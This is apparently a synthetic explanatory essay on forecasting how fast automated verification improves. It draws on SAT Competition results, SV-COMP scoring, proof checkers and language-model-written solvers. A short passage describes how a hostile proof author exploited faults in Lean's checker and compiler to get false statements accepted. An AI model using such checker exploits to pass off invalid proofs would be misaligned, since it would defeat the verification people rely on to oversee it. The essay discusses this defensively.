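# Forecasting how fast automated verification is improving, from competitions and red-team programs

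## What is automated verification, and what would a forecast of it predict?

Automated verification uses software to prove that a program, circuit or neural network meets a stated requirement for every possible input, or to find an input for which it fails. Chip designers have relied on it for decades, but it remains rare in ordinary software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, lists an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack among the large programs that people have proved correct. He adds that even medical device and aircraft engineers seldom use the method, because the proofs take PhD-level training and much labour. AI systems that write proofs may be changing this. To forecast how fast, it helps to know the parts of automated verification and which of them is expected to improve.

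### Specifications, verifiers and proof checkers

A proof about a program needs a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. A specification usually has a precondition, which states what the program may assume about its input, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of its output. For a sorting program, the postcondition might require the output to be in increasing order. But a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Even specialists often make mistakes like this. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) found defects in roughly 10% of the reference specifications in two benchmarks for AI systems that write verified programs.

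A verifier takes a system and a specification and returns true, false or unknown. Many verifiers search for a violation. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues describe the procedure for neural networks in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, and it is much the same for ordinary code. The verifier encodes the system and the *negation* of the specification as one set of constraints and passes them to a solver. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, those values are a counterexample, an input on which the system violates its specification. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the specification holds. If time runs out, the result is unknown. The solver may be a SAT solver, which decides whether a logical formula of yes-or-no variables can be made true, or an SMT solver, which also handles arithmetic and other things that programs contain.

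A fully automatic tool needs only the program and the specification. With an interactive theorem prover, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, a person or an AI system writes the proof step by step, and the prover displays what remains to be proved after each step. Tools like Dafny and Verus fall in between. The programmer adds hints to the code, and an SMT solver handles the rest of the proof. The most important hint is the loop invariant, a condition that is true before a loop starts and remains true after every pass through it. *AutoSpec* (2026) attributes the limits of solver-based tools to the logic their specifications must be written in and to the solving procedures they use. Interactive provers accept far richer statements, but the proofs take much more work.

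An example in Feng and colleagues' paper shows a limit of automatic proof. Their tool, Velvet, took a program of a few lines that decides whether a number is not prime, and broke the claim that the program is correct into 15 smaller statements. Automatic methods proved 14 of them. The last needed a written proof because it is a fact of number theory: a number above 1 is prime exactly when nothing between 2 and its square root divides it.

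A proof checker checks each step of a proof, no matter who or what wrote it. Checking a proof is easy, even though finding one can be extremely hard. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions a checker for one proof system that is 300 lines of Python. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) puts the trusted core that a verification platform needs at a few thousand lines. De Moura created Lean, so he is not a neutral party, but his reasoning is sound. If the checker is small and correct, it doesn't matter how unreliable the proof's author is, because the checker will reject any invalid proof that a language model produces.

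The condition that the checker be correct can fail. *The Lean Language Reference* (2026), by Lean's developer, Lean FRO, records that developers repaired a fault in July 2026 that let a malicious program make the checker accept any statement, true or false. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a "proof" that exploited Lean's compiler instead of the checker's core, which was sound. The compiler's version of one text-handling function disagreed with the function's logical definition. A listing of the proof's assumptions showed that it relied on the compiler. Such faults are rare and developers fix them quickly, but anyone who plans to rely on proofs written by a hostile system has to take them into account.

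### A worked example

One failing test is enough to show that a program is wrong, but passing tests cannot show that it is right unless they cover every input. A quiz in Communications of the ACM illustrates this with versions of binary search, the standard way to find an item in a sorted list. Binary search looks at the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. Readers could show that a faulty version was wrong with a single failing case, but they needed an argument to show that the working version was correct.

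Binary search has a famous fault of its own. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that the version in a well-known textbook by Jon Bentley contained a bug, although Bentley had both proved it correct and tested it. Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, had the same bug, and it lay there for about nine years. The fault is in the line that computes the middle position:

`mid = (lo + hi) / 2`

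The largest value a 32-bit signed integer can hold is 2³¹ − 1 (2,147,483,647). If `lo` is 1,500,000,000 and `hi` is 2,000,000,000, each fits, but their sum, 3,500,000,000, does not. On a machine where numbers wrap around, the sum becomes 3,500,000,000 − 2³² = −794,967,296, and half of that is −397,483,648. The search then uses this negative number as a list position, which makes a Java program stop with an error. The C standard leaves the result of the addition undefined, so a C program may do anything.

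These two numbers are a counterexample, and a tool can find one automatically. The documentation of SBV, a verification library for the Haskell language, includes this case, in which the tool sets both `lo` and `hi` to 2,147,483,647 and gets a midpoint of −1.

The usual repair is

`mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2`

With the numbers above, it gives the correct result, 1,500,000,000 + 250,000,000 = 1,750,000,000. A general proof that it is safe assumes 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ M, where M = 2³¹ − 1.

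1. *The subtraction.* Because lo ≤ hi, the difference hi − lo is at least 0. Because lo ≥ 0, it is at most hi, and so at most M. It fits.
2. *The division.* Let d be half of hi − lo, rounded down. Then 0 ≤ d ≤ hi − lo.
3. *The addition.* lo + d is at least lo, hence at least 0, and at most lo + (hi − lo) = hi, hence at most M. It fits.

The sum lo + d also has the intended value. Since lo is a whole number, adding it before or after rounding gives the same result, so lo + d equals (lo + hi)/2, computed in ordinary arithmetic and rounded down. SBV proves both facts automatically.

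The repair is safe only for inputs that satisfy the proof's precondition. If `lo` could be −2,000,000,000 while `hi` is 2,000,000,000, the subtraction would give 4,000,000,000 and overflow, whereas the original formula would correctly return 0.

Those three steps cover about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs of numbers. A computer testing a billion pairs a second would need about 73 years to try them all. About half of those pairs make the original formula overflow, so random tests of that one line would have exposed the bug at once. But programmers tested the whole search on lists of the size they had, and the bug appears only when a list has roughly a billion items.

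Bentley missed the bug in his proof for a related reason. He assumed the line averaged two whole numbers, which is true for mathematical integers but not always for a machine's integers. Bloch concluded that a proof without tests is not enough.

The new proof also doesn't show that the search finds the right item. Suppose a programmer writes `lo = mid` where the search needs `lo = mid + 1`. With `lo` = 0, `hi` = 1 and the target in position 1, the midpoint is 0, so the program sets `lo` to 0 again and runs forever without overflowing. Ruling this out requires a larger specification, which states that if the list is sorted, the program halts, any position it returns holds the target, and it reports the target absent only when it is. It also requires a loop invariant, which states that if the target is in the list, it lies between positions `lo` and `hi`.

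The same thing happens with full-scale programs. De Moura reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for data under a gigabyte. The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, then had an AI agent test the program on more than 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code. It found a crash in the code that reads archive files, which nobody had verified, and an integer overflow in Lean's supporting C++ code, where adding 24 to a very large number wrapped around to a small one.

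### Why AI safety needs a date

Proof-based AI safety is the proposal to rely on AI systems only where a checked proof shows that they meet a safety specification. Tegmark and Omohundro support it by arguing that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood, and in 2023 they expected it to become technically feasible soon. The version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) also requires a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts. The value of any such scheme depends heavily on timing, because a proof method cannot prevent the release of dangerous systems if it matures after they are released. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that one of their own routes, in which an AI system converts its own knowledge into provable code, may work only once AI has reached human level in general, which may be too late. Because the dates are uncertain, Dalrymple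 and colleagues propose a portfolio of methods, in which easier tests provide some protection now while stronger methods develop. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification and the portfolio idea but thinks that many papers substantially over-claim. A forecast can help estimate whether the tools are likely to be ready in time, though it cannot settle whether the proposal is right in principle.

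### Five things that could improve

Improvement in automated verification could mean that tools solve a larger share of test problems or handle larger systems, that each verified line of code costs less, that the work requires less expertise, or that people can state and prove more kinds of property. Forecasters need to specify which they are predicting, because one can improve without the others.

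The share of test problems solved is the easiest measure of progress to calculate, but it depends entirely on which problems are in the test. Dolcetti and colleagues point out that the networks in the main competition for neural-network verification have between a few hundred and a few million parameters, while large language models can have hundreds of billions. Tools could solve every problem in such a set without getting any closer to verifying a language model.

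Cost and size have a less obvious relation. The standard reference point is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. By Kleppmann's figures its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a person-day for every line of code. It is tempting to multiply that rate up or down. But Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* collects evidence that effort grows with the square of code size. If a project of L lines took P person-years, one of n lines would then take

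P × (n / L)²

If proof effort grows with the square of program size, and seL4 took about 20 person-years for about 10,000 lines, then a program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years. AI help that made the work ten times faster would reduce this to 200. On a fixed budget, the same speed-up would increase the size of the largest feasible program only by a factor of the square root of ten, a little over three. Effort per line would also rise with size, so a quick proof of a small library would reveal little about how long a large one would take. The square law rests on thin data, mostly from seL4 itself, and could well be wrong for proofs that AI systems write.

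The expertise that verification requires is partly separate from its cost. Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred people in the world can write proofs like seL4's. AI systems can take over much of that writing, which leaves people with what *Asking the Right Question* (2026) calls "checking that the formal statement is the theorem we meant." That job is smaller, but it still takes someone who can read a formal statement and notice what is missing from it, so a company could buy proofs for almost nothing and still have no employee who understands what they prove.

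The range of properties that tools can verify automatically may be the slowest to grow. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) notes that fully automatic tools do well in restricted domains but have trouble expressing the full meaning of rich programs. Making the solver faster does not widen the range of properties it can handle. Sometimes the theory is also missing. *A Strange Attractor* reports that the multicore version of seL4 remains unverified because researchers lack good frameworks for reasoning about concurrent programs. Some properties, such as "no overflow", are easy to state. Tegmark and Omohundro give "don't drive humanity extinct" as an example from the other extreme, and set it aside in favour of easier problems.

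The evidence comes from competitions, red-team exercises, and AI proof-writing results. Competitions run many verifiers on the same problems under the same limits of time and memory. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the 2026 software contest, in which 61 verifiers for C faced 36,402 tasks covering six properties, including "no overflow". In red-team exercises, hired attackers target a system after its builders have proved parts of it correct, as in HACMS, the high-assurance drone program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. AI proof-writing results give the number of formal statements an AI system proved, with a proof checker confirming each one. Competitions bear mainly on the share of problems solved, and AI results on cost and expertise. Red-team exercises test whether the properties people chose to prove were the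 ones that mattered to an attacker, which none of the five quantities measures.

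## How can progress be measured when the tests change every year?

The winners of the SAT Competition, a yearly contest for SAT solvers, solved 306 problems in 2024, 327 in 2025 and 276 in 2026. These scores are not evidence that solvers improved and then got much worse, because the organisers changed both the problems and the computers every year. Raw scores from other verification contests usually aren't comparable across years either.

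SAT solving is still the best place to look for a trend, which matters because many verifiers pass their hardest work to a SAT solver. The SAT contest has run since 2002. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) notes that solvers still use a file format from 1993. A program from the 1990s can therefore, with some repair, attempt a problem from last year.

### Why yearly scores do not form a trend

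Most of the problems are new each year. *The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) lists 400 problems, of which 300 had never appeared in a contest. The 2025 set also had 400, including 184 new submissions (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025). For 2026, the rules allowed between 300 and 600 (SAT Competition, *Competition Tracks*). The 2026 winner's total, reported in the research group SAtRes' account of the event, *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), could therefore be anywhere from 46% to 92% of the set.

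The way new problems enter the contest also hides progress. The SAT Competition's 2025 call required each main-track team to submit 20 new problems. At least ten had to take MiniSat, a well-known older solver, more than a minute, but the team's own solver had to finish them within an hour. The upper limit on difficulty therefore rises as solvers improve. If every team's solver became ten times faster, the teams could submit harder problems the next year, and the share of problems the winner solves might stay the same.

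Keeping the old problems would not help for long, because a test that every entrant passes cannot show which is better. When Fichte and colleagues tried test problems from a challenge held in 1992–93, a modern solver finished almost all of them in under a second each. The organisers of the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026), a sister contest whose constraints are weighted sums of yes-or-no variables, limited the number of easy problems in their latest round and also changed the ranking rule.

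Changes in hardware also affect the scores. The 2024 contest ran on StarExec, a shared cluster where developers were used to 128 GB of memory. The 2025 contest moved to a cluster in Munich with 30 GB, where several runs crashed, and the 2026 contest moved again, to Karlsruhe. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran the top two solvers of 2025 on the same 400 problems, using their own computers. The winner solved 334 instead of 327, and the runner-up 331 instead of 321, which halved the winner's lead. The winning scores of 2024 and 2025 differed by 21 problems, so a change of machine could account for a good part of the difference.

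Developers also practise on published problems. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) notes that the 2022 winner was based on the 2021 winner, and that its developers could test it on the 2021 problems. The newer solver beat the older one on those problems, but the older solver ranks first in the paper's chart for the 2022 problems, which neither team had seen.

Scoring rules change too. Solvers in the main track must now give a witness with every answer that a second program can check, either an assignment that makes the formula true or a proof that none exists. If the checker runs out of time, the problem counts as unsolved. These rules make the results far more trustworthy, but an old solver that writes no proofs would get no credit for any formula that cannot be made true.

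### Changing only the tool

A contest score depends on at least three things. Let S(T, P, M) be the number of problems in set P that tool T solves on machine M, where M includes the limits on time and memory. The difference between the raw scores of 2024 and 2025 is

S(T₂₀₂₅, P₂₀₂₅, M₂₀₂₅) − S(T₂₀₂₄, P₂₀₂₄, M₂₀₂₄)

and all three quantities changed. A same-conditions comparison picks one set and one machine, and computes

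S(T₂₀₂₅, P, M) − S(T₂₀₂₄, P, M)

so that only the tools differ. The idea is trivial. The work lies in getting twenty-year-old research software to run.

Biere and colleagues tested 24 solvers, most of them past contest winners and the oldest from 1992. Some of the programs were no longer on the web, so their developers searched old computers for them. The team then repaired the programs that had problems. zChaff, an important solver from the early 2000s, had errors that appeared on 64-bit machines, and Boehm1, the 1992 winner, could not read a formula with more than 1,000 variables. The team ran every solver on the same model of processor from 2016, with 5,000 seconds and 127 GB of memory per problem. The roughly 2,000 problems came from the contests of 2002, 2011, 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022. After the repairs, no two solvers gave contradictory answers.

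The comparison used six sets of problems because even a comparison like this can favour newer tools. Their developers may have practised on the older problems, and the organisers chose the recent problems with recent solvers in mind. Laurent Simon, one of the contest's founders, raised the second objection and suggested that the apparent progress might not show up on the 2011 problems. Newer solvers generally solved more problems on all six sets, including the 2011 set. The 2002 set is probably the fairest to the old solvers, since recent developers are unlikely to have tuned for it, and the four best solvers on that set were the winners of 2019 to 2022.

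Most years brought little improvement, and the paper estimates that larger jumps came every three to five years. However, it describes only two major ones. The first, around 2005 or 2006, came from preprocessing, which simplifies a formula before the search starts. The second appears in 2016 on the older problems and in 2019 on the newest. The paper attributes it to a mixture of techniques, including local search, which starts from a complete guess and repairs it. Two big jumps in thirty years are weak evidence that jumps come at regular intervals. A forecaster who fitted a smooth curve to this record might get the average right and still be wrong about most individual years.

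The museum was a response to a claim that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in close to two decades. Biere and colleagues attribute the claim to Karem Sakallah and Joao Marques-Silva, who wrote Grasp, the 1990s solver that introduced the learning method almost every modern solver uses. The museum rules out stagnation, but it is less clear whether it refutes the claim as worded. Someone could accept every chart in the paper and still say that, since preprocessing arrived, many small gains have added up without a breakthrough.

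The authors concede that they all enter or organise the contest and that they benefit from good news about solvers. Biere has an especially large stake. He won an award in 2026 for writing solvers whose code many winners have built on, according to the University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals*. The data and the repaired programs are public, so a sceptic can rerun the experiment. This addresses most worries about the numbers, but not about the choice of problems, because all six sets came from the contest.

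### How much of the gain came from faster computers?

The museum keeps the hardware fixed, so it cannot be used to measure how much hardware contributed. In 2020, Fichte and colleagues had designed an experiment to measure this. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a server from 2019. Each solver was tested on 200 problems, with limits of 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory per problem. The table gives the number of problems solved.

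| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege_v3 (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| **Average of old solvers** | **52.7** | **80.0** |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| **Average of new solvers** | **93.7** | **191.0** |

On average, a new computer alone raised the number of problems solved from 52.7 to 80.0, a gain of 27.3. New solvers alone raised it to 93.7, a gain of 41.0. Together they added 138.3, which is 70 more than the sum of the separate gains, and those 70 problems needed both the new computer and the new solvers.

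The share that belongs to algorithms therefore depends on the order of counting. If the computer changes first, the new solvers add the remaining 111.0 problems, or 80% of the total. If the solvers change first, they add only 41.0, or 30%. A reasonable compromise is to average the two orders:

- algorithms: (41.0 + 111.0) / 2 = 76.0 problems, or 55%
- hardware: (27.3 + 97.3) / 2 = 62.3 problems, or 45%

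We can also count a problem as solved if any of the three solvers in a group solved it. The old solvers then total 87 on the old computer and 124 on the new one, while the new solvers total 124 on the old computer and 198 on the new one. By this measure, the new solvers and the new computer contributed equally to the improvement.

Some solvers gained much more from new hardware than others. With twenty years of hardware improvements, Grasp solved three more problems and siege_v3 solved 56 more. MapleSat19, which had won the 2019 contest, was the best of the six solvers on the new computer but the worst of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern machines. Hardware and algorithms multiply each other's effects, so a forecast that extrapolated each alone and added the results would have missed half of the gain. A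 slowdown in either one would also reduce the gain from the other.

Biere and colleagues call the experiment "bogus", mainly because nobody checked the solvers' answers and some were wrong. On one problem, zChaff wrongly reported within a tenth of a second, without making a single decision, that the formula could be true. Grasp made the same mistake. Biere and colleagues also found nine more inconsistent answers among the old solvers' results on new hardware, and seven among the new solvers' results on old hardware. The criticism is fair, but it strengthens the case for algorithms, because a wrong answer from an old solver counted as a solved problem and made the old solvers look better than they were. Another weakness is that the new solvers on the new computer solved 191 of the 200 problems, which left almost no room to measure further progress.

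Extra hardware seems to help less among the best solvers in the current contest. SAtRes reports that in 2026 the best sequential solver, with 5,000 seconds per problem, solved 276 problems. The best parallel solver solved 300 with 32 cores for 1,000 seconds, and 301 with 800 cores for 200 seconds. Assuming each track used the same problems, the 800-core run solved 25 more than the sequential solver with 32 times as much total computing. This comparison is rough because the solvers and machines also differed. The large cluster did produce its answers much sooner.

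AI forecasters were using records like these before either experiment. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) collected performance data on SAT solving, board games, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Grace wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, to learn how quickly algorithms might improve after human-level AI arrives. She estimated that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. In the compromise split above, 76 to 62, the gains from algorithms are a little above that range.

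For SAT solvers, Grace found that performance in the contests of the time rose by 5 to 15% a year, depending on the type of problem. At those rates, it would double in about five to fourteen years. Retrospective studies, which used problems chosen afterwards, showed much faster progress. That gap is a good reason for the museum's six separate sets, because the choice of problems strongly affects the measured growth rate.

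### The winners since 2023, and the arrival of language models

*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) compares the overall winners of 2023 to 2026 on the same 189 families of related formulas, drawn from two decades of contests. Each solver ran on identical cloud machines with 600 seconds per problem. The 2023 winner was the best of the four in 16.9% of families, the 2024 winner in 32.0%, the 2025 winner in 30.5% and the 2026 winner in 20.6%.

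The newest solver won in about a fifth of the families, but it would have won in almost all of them if solvers improved across the board each year. Recent progress seems to consist largely of getting better at particular kinds of problem. For instance, the 2026 winner combines the established solver Kissat with a tool that exploits symmetries in the formula, which helps only when the formula has them. These percentages are weak evidence that general progress has slowed, because they ignore the size of each win and 600 seconds is much less than the contest allows. They more strongly support the view that a single overall score hides a lot of variation between families.

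Over the same period, language models began to write the solvers. In the simplest approach, a model rewrites a few of the rules of thumb that guide a solver's search. Sun and colleagues' AutoSAT, which takes this approach, beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of problems but beat Kissat on only four. The developers of the 2025 contest winner also used language models to improve an existing solver.

Yu and colleagues, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, gave AI agents control of an entire program. Their system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers from 2024. In each round, the agents planned a change, edited code across hundreds of files, and tested the result on the 400 problems of the 2024 contest. Automatic checks rejected versions that crashed, gave wrong answers or produced invalid proofs. After 70 rounds, the team tested the evolved solvers on the 2025 problems, which had not been used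 to develop them. The best solved 347. On the same machines, the official 2025 winner solved 334 and the runner-up, a version of Kissat, solved 331.

This is a proper comparison, made under the same conditions and on fresh problems. The lead of 13 is large compared with the official winner's lead of three over the runner-up. Language models had helped with the official winner too, so Yu and colleagues are not quite right to describe the result as a victory over human-designed solvers. Kissat is the better human baseline, and the lead over it is 16.

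Green and colleagues abandoned the general-purpose solver. For each of the 189 families, they gave 80% of the formulas to a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and asked it to write a solver for that family from scratch. They kept the other 20% for testing. Each solver took an average of an hour and a half and $37 to produce. The best one for each family beat the best of the four contest winners in 64% of families. Its score, the average running time with unsolved problems counted at twice the time limit, was 12 times better on average, or five times better including the time to check its answers.

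Many of these specialists won by identifying the problem that the formula encoded. One recognises a puzzle about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves that it has no solution by showing that there are more rooks than rows. A checker confirms every proof, but the time this takes can cancel out the gain. In one family, the specialist scored 917 times better than the contest winner before checking time was counted and more than three times worse afterwards, because its proofs were quick to write but very slow to check.

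These solvers are tuned as thoroughly as possible to a known test. Results on the held-out formulas show that the gains carry over to new problems of a familiar kind, but most of the solvers exit immediately without an answer on formulas from other families. A forecast should therefore not treat the fivefold figure as a fivefold improvement in SAT solving as a whole. The figure applies to a company that solves thousands of similar problems. In the paper's simulations, building a specialized solver was the best policy for most families once there were more than about 2,000 problems to solve.

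The approach has still produced a strong general solver. Green and colleagues report that a solver they assembled from over a hundred early specialists won the SAT track of the 2026 contest. The 2026 rules put AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in separate sub-tracks, where they can't win the regular prizes. This breaks the series again, because the regular winners may no longer include the year's best solver. A future museum of solvers will have to include winners from both the regular tracks and the AI sub-tracks.

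### Do faster SAT solvers make faster verifiers?

The comparisons so far gave each solver one formula at a time. Verifiers often call a solver repeatedly on slightly altered formulas, letting it reuse what it has already worked out. Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested this incremental use in 2021 on MaxSAT problems, where the goal is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. Biere and colleagues cite the result, although it counts against their own side. They report that the contest winners of 2016 to 2020 beat MiniSat, whose best-known version dates from 2008, on only two families of problems.

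Other uses show clearer gains. Biere and colleagues also cite a study of incremental solving in which their solver, CaDiCaL, beat MiniSat by a large margin at finding variables that have the same value in every solution. In another study they cite, Bruno Dutertre ran solvers from 2019 on formulas from SMT solvers about fixed-width machine numbers. The newer solvers also beat MiniSat, but they ranked differently than in the contest, where the second-best solver in his study had finished seventh. SAT solvers have improved, but how much a user benefits depends on the task.

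Green and colleagues tested their specialist solver in working verification tools, including CBMC, which checks C programs. On held-out formulas from CBMC, the specialist beat the contest winners, with scores between 1.5 and 1.9 times better. They then installed it inside CBMC and ran CBMC on 15 new verification tasks. CBMC finished all 15 with its usual solvers but only 14 with the specialist, or 13 when a checker had to confirm the answers. On the 13 tasks that every version finished, CBMC took about 2.6 times as long with the specialist as without it, and about nine times as long with checking. Kani, a similar tool for Rust, also became slower with the specialist.

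This is partly because the usual versions of these tools accept their solver's answer without a proof, while the specialist solvers always spend time writing one. The specialist solvers also lack the incremental mode that the tools rely on. Both obstacles look fixable, and on another task, checking whether two circuits are equivalent, the specialist solvers made the whole process faster on the new designs they could handle. But a forecast for software verification that applied SAT solvers' rate of improvement unchanged would probably be too optimistic.

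The museum's pattern of slow gains and occasional jumps could be checked against other kinds of prover, starting with those in SMT-COMP (SMT solvers), CASC (automatic theorem provers) and the hardware model checking competition, whose entrants prove properties of circuits. Dutertre's study suggests that SMT solvers can benefit from some of the SAT gains. Yearly rankings are little help, because a prover can win without having improved. FORSYTE's *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026* (2026), for example, reports that the prover Vampire won every theorem-proving category of CASC, but doing so would not have required Vampire to improve since the year before. Measuring improvement requires running the old version again, as the software verification contest does with some tools whose developers no longer enter them.

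## What does the software verification competition show?

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) is the largest regular test of automatic verifiers for ordinary code. It began in 2012 and held its 15th edition in 2026. Entrants must analyse whole programs, so it comes closer than the SAT contest to measuring something a software company could use. The organisers also rerun retired tools, so each year's results include a small comparison of old and new tools under the same conditions.

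### Tasks, witnesses and points

Each task pairs a program with a property, and the organisers already know whether the program has that property. For C programs, the 2026 contest used six properties. The most common is reachability, which concerns whether the program can ever call a function that signals an error. Tasks use it to check whether an assertion in the code can fail. The other five are that the program uses memory safely, frees all its memory before it ends, never overflows a signed integer, has no data races (unsafe simultaneous access to memory by two threads), and always terminates.

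Most of these properties need no specification from the programmer. Verifiers check any other requirement, such as binary search finding the right item, only if someone has written it into the code as an assertion.

A verifier gets 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. It can use four processing units, but time on each one counts toward the limit, so a tool that keeps all four busy has less than four minutes. The verifier returns true, false or no verdict. In most categories it must also supply a witness, which describes a path to the fault if the answer is false and usually contains loop invariants if the answer is true. Separate programs called validators then have 90 seconds to confirm a fault or five minutes to confirm a proof.

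A validator's approval is weaker evidence than a proof checker's, because validators are complicated programs and several are versions of verifiers in the same contest. Beyer and Strejček report that UAutomizer, the best validator of proofs in 2026, made about 74,000 correct decisions and wrongly confirmed 11 witnesses. These counts are approximate, because for most witnesses the organisers decide what is correct by a vote among the validators.

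The scoring punishes mistakes heavily:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct proof, confirmed where the rules require it | +2 |
| Real fault, confirmed | +1 |
| No answer, or a right answer that no validator confirmed | 0 |
| False alarm | −16 |
| Wrong proof | −32 |

Suppose a tool answers true, meaning that the program is correct, and has probability p of being right. Its expected score is 2p − 32(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 16/17, or about 94%. The threshold for reporting a fault is the same. Wild guessing therefore loses points on average, but a tool whose proofs were right only 95% of the time would still gain by reporting them.

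Scores for groups of categories are not simple sums. If a group has k categories, and a tool earns sᵢ points in category i, which has nᵢ tasks, its score for the group is

(s₁/n₁ + … + sₖ/nₖ) × (n₁ + … + nₖ)/k

Normalisation gives every category the same weight, whatever its size. In a group with one category of 100 tasks and one of 900, a tool that earns 100 points in each gets a normalised score of (1 + 0.11) × 500, or about 556. A tool that earns 20 points in the small category and 400 in the large one has more than twice as many points in total, but its normalised score is about 322.

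### What the tools could do in 2026

The table shows the winner of each main C category in 2026, from Beyer and Strejček's report.

| Category | Winner | Score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | CPAchecker | 12,866 of 23,331 (55%) | 8,053 of 14,375 (56%) |
| Memory safety | Symbiotic | 4,738 of 6,529 (73%) | 3,834 of 4,145 (92%) |
| Concurrency | Deagle | 4,630 of 5,656 (82%) | 2,513 of 3,124 (80%) |
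| Overflow | UParalizer | 11,049 of 13,281 (83%) | 6,700 of 8,218 (82%) |
| Termination | PROTON | 3,368 of 3,734 (90%) | 1,780 of 2,146 (83%) |
| Real software systems | Mopsa | 2,746 of 7,140 (38%) | 1,920 of 4,394 (44%) |
| All C tasks | UAutomizer | 31,472 of 60,609 (52%) | 16,550 of 36,402 (45%) |

UAutomizer won overall, although the runner-up, CPAchecker, solved 21,632 tasks, 5,082 more than UAutomizer. Most of the difference comes from one reachability category, Hardness, which has 6,789 programs, all of them correct. CPAchecker's score there corresponds to about 4,300 proofs and UAutomizer's to about 330. Normalisation shrinks this advantage, and UAutomizer did better on termination, overflow and concurrency.

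The share of tasks solved therefore depends on a few large collections. Besides Hardness, these include Juliet, a public suite of small artificial programs with known kinds of fault, which supplies 9,503 of the memory-safety and overflow tasks. Together, the two make up 45% of all the C tasks. CPAchecker earned every available point on Juliet's memory-safety tasks, so that part of the contest can no longer show improvement. A forecaster who extrapolated the raw share of tasks solved would mainly be predicting how the organisers will expand these collections.

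Results on real software were much worse and varied widely. In SV-COMP's tables, Mopsa earned 3,456 of 4,440 points for reachability in Linux device drivers and 50 of 54 for overflow in programs that use uthash, a small library for hash tables. But the best scores were 14 of 100 for overflow in BusyBox, a collection of Unix utilities, and 26 of 231 for memory safety in coreutils, the standard Unix command-line tools. The best score on tasks Intel contributed from its TDX Module, a piece of security-critical firmware, was 71 of 1,014.

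These low scores are a better measure than the 52% overall of how far automatic tools are from handling ordinary software. They probably understate what an expert could do with the same tools, since an expert can break a program into parts and supply invariants. The device driver results suggest that tools can handle real code when their developers have worked on that kind of code for years.

#### How often are the proofs wrong?

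UAutomizer reported three wrong proofs and seven false alarms across all the C tasks. It gave "true" as its answer about 11,900 times, so roughly one in 4,000 of its proofs was wrong. CPAchecker reported no wrong proofs.

Among the medallists in the separate categories, the wrong proofs came from memory safety (two), concurrency (26) and Java (14), where the 2026 rules did not require a confirmed witness for a true answer. There is only weak evidence that the witness rule explains why the other categories had none. The organisers penalise a wrong proof whether or not a validator would have rejected it, and concurrent programs are hard to analyse anyway.

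The error rate on unfamiliar programs is probably higher, because developers can see the tasks and their expected answers before the contest. The organisers freeze the task set roughly two weeks before practice ends, so the final contest has no hidden tasks. During practice, they ran 7.5 million trial runs, compared with about 1.07 million runs in the final, and gave the results to the teams, who could repair their tools and resubmit. This makes SV-COMP more vulnerable to tuning than the SAT contest, which uses many new problems each year.

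The two chairs also have a stake in the results, since Beyer works on CPAchecker and Strejček on Symbiotic, which came second and third overall. But the tasks, tools and results are public, and the overall winner comes from a different university. I worry less that the choice of tasks favours certain tools than that it influences research. Moloney, Dyer and Sherman (2026) point out in *Demonstrating ARG-V's Generation of Realistic Java Benchmarks for SV-COMP* that the mix of programs in the contest affects how developers build their verifiers.

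 Their tool, ARG-V, helps to widen the mix by turning Java projects from GitHub into tasks.

### Comparing one year with another

The C task set grew from 15,201 tasks in 2021 to 30,300 in 2024, 33,353 in 2025 and 36,402 in 2026. The number of verifiers rose from 62 in 2025 to 74 in 2026, but 29 of those 74 were retired tools that the organisers ran themselves. This growth shows that the contest is healthy, but not that tools have improved.

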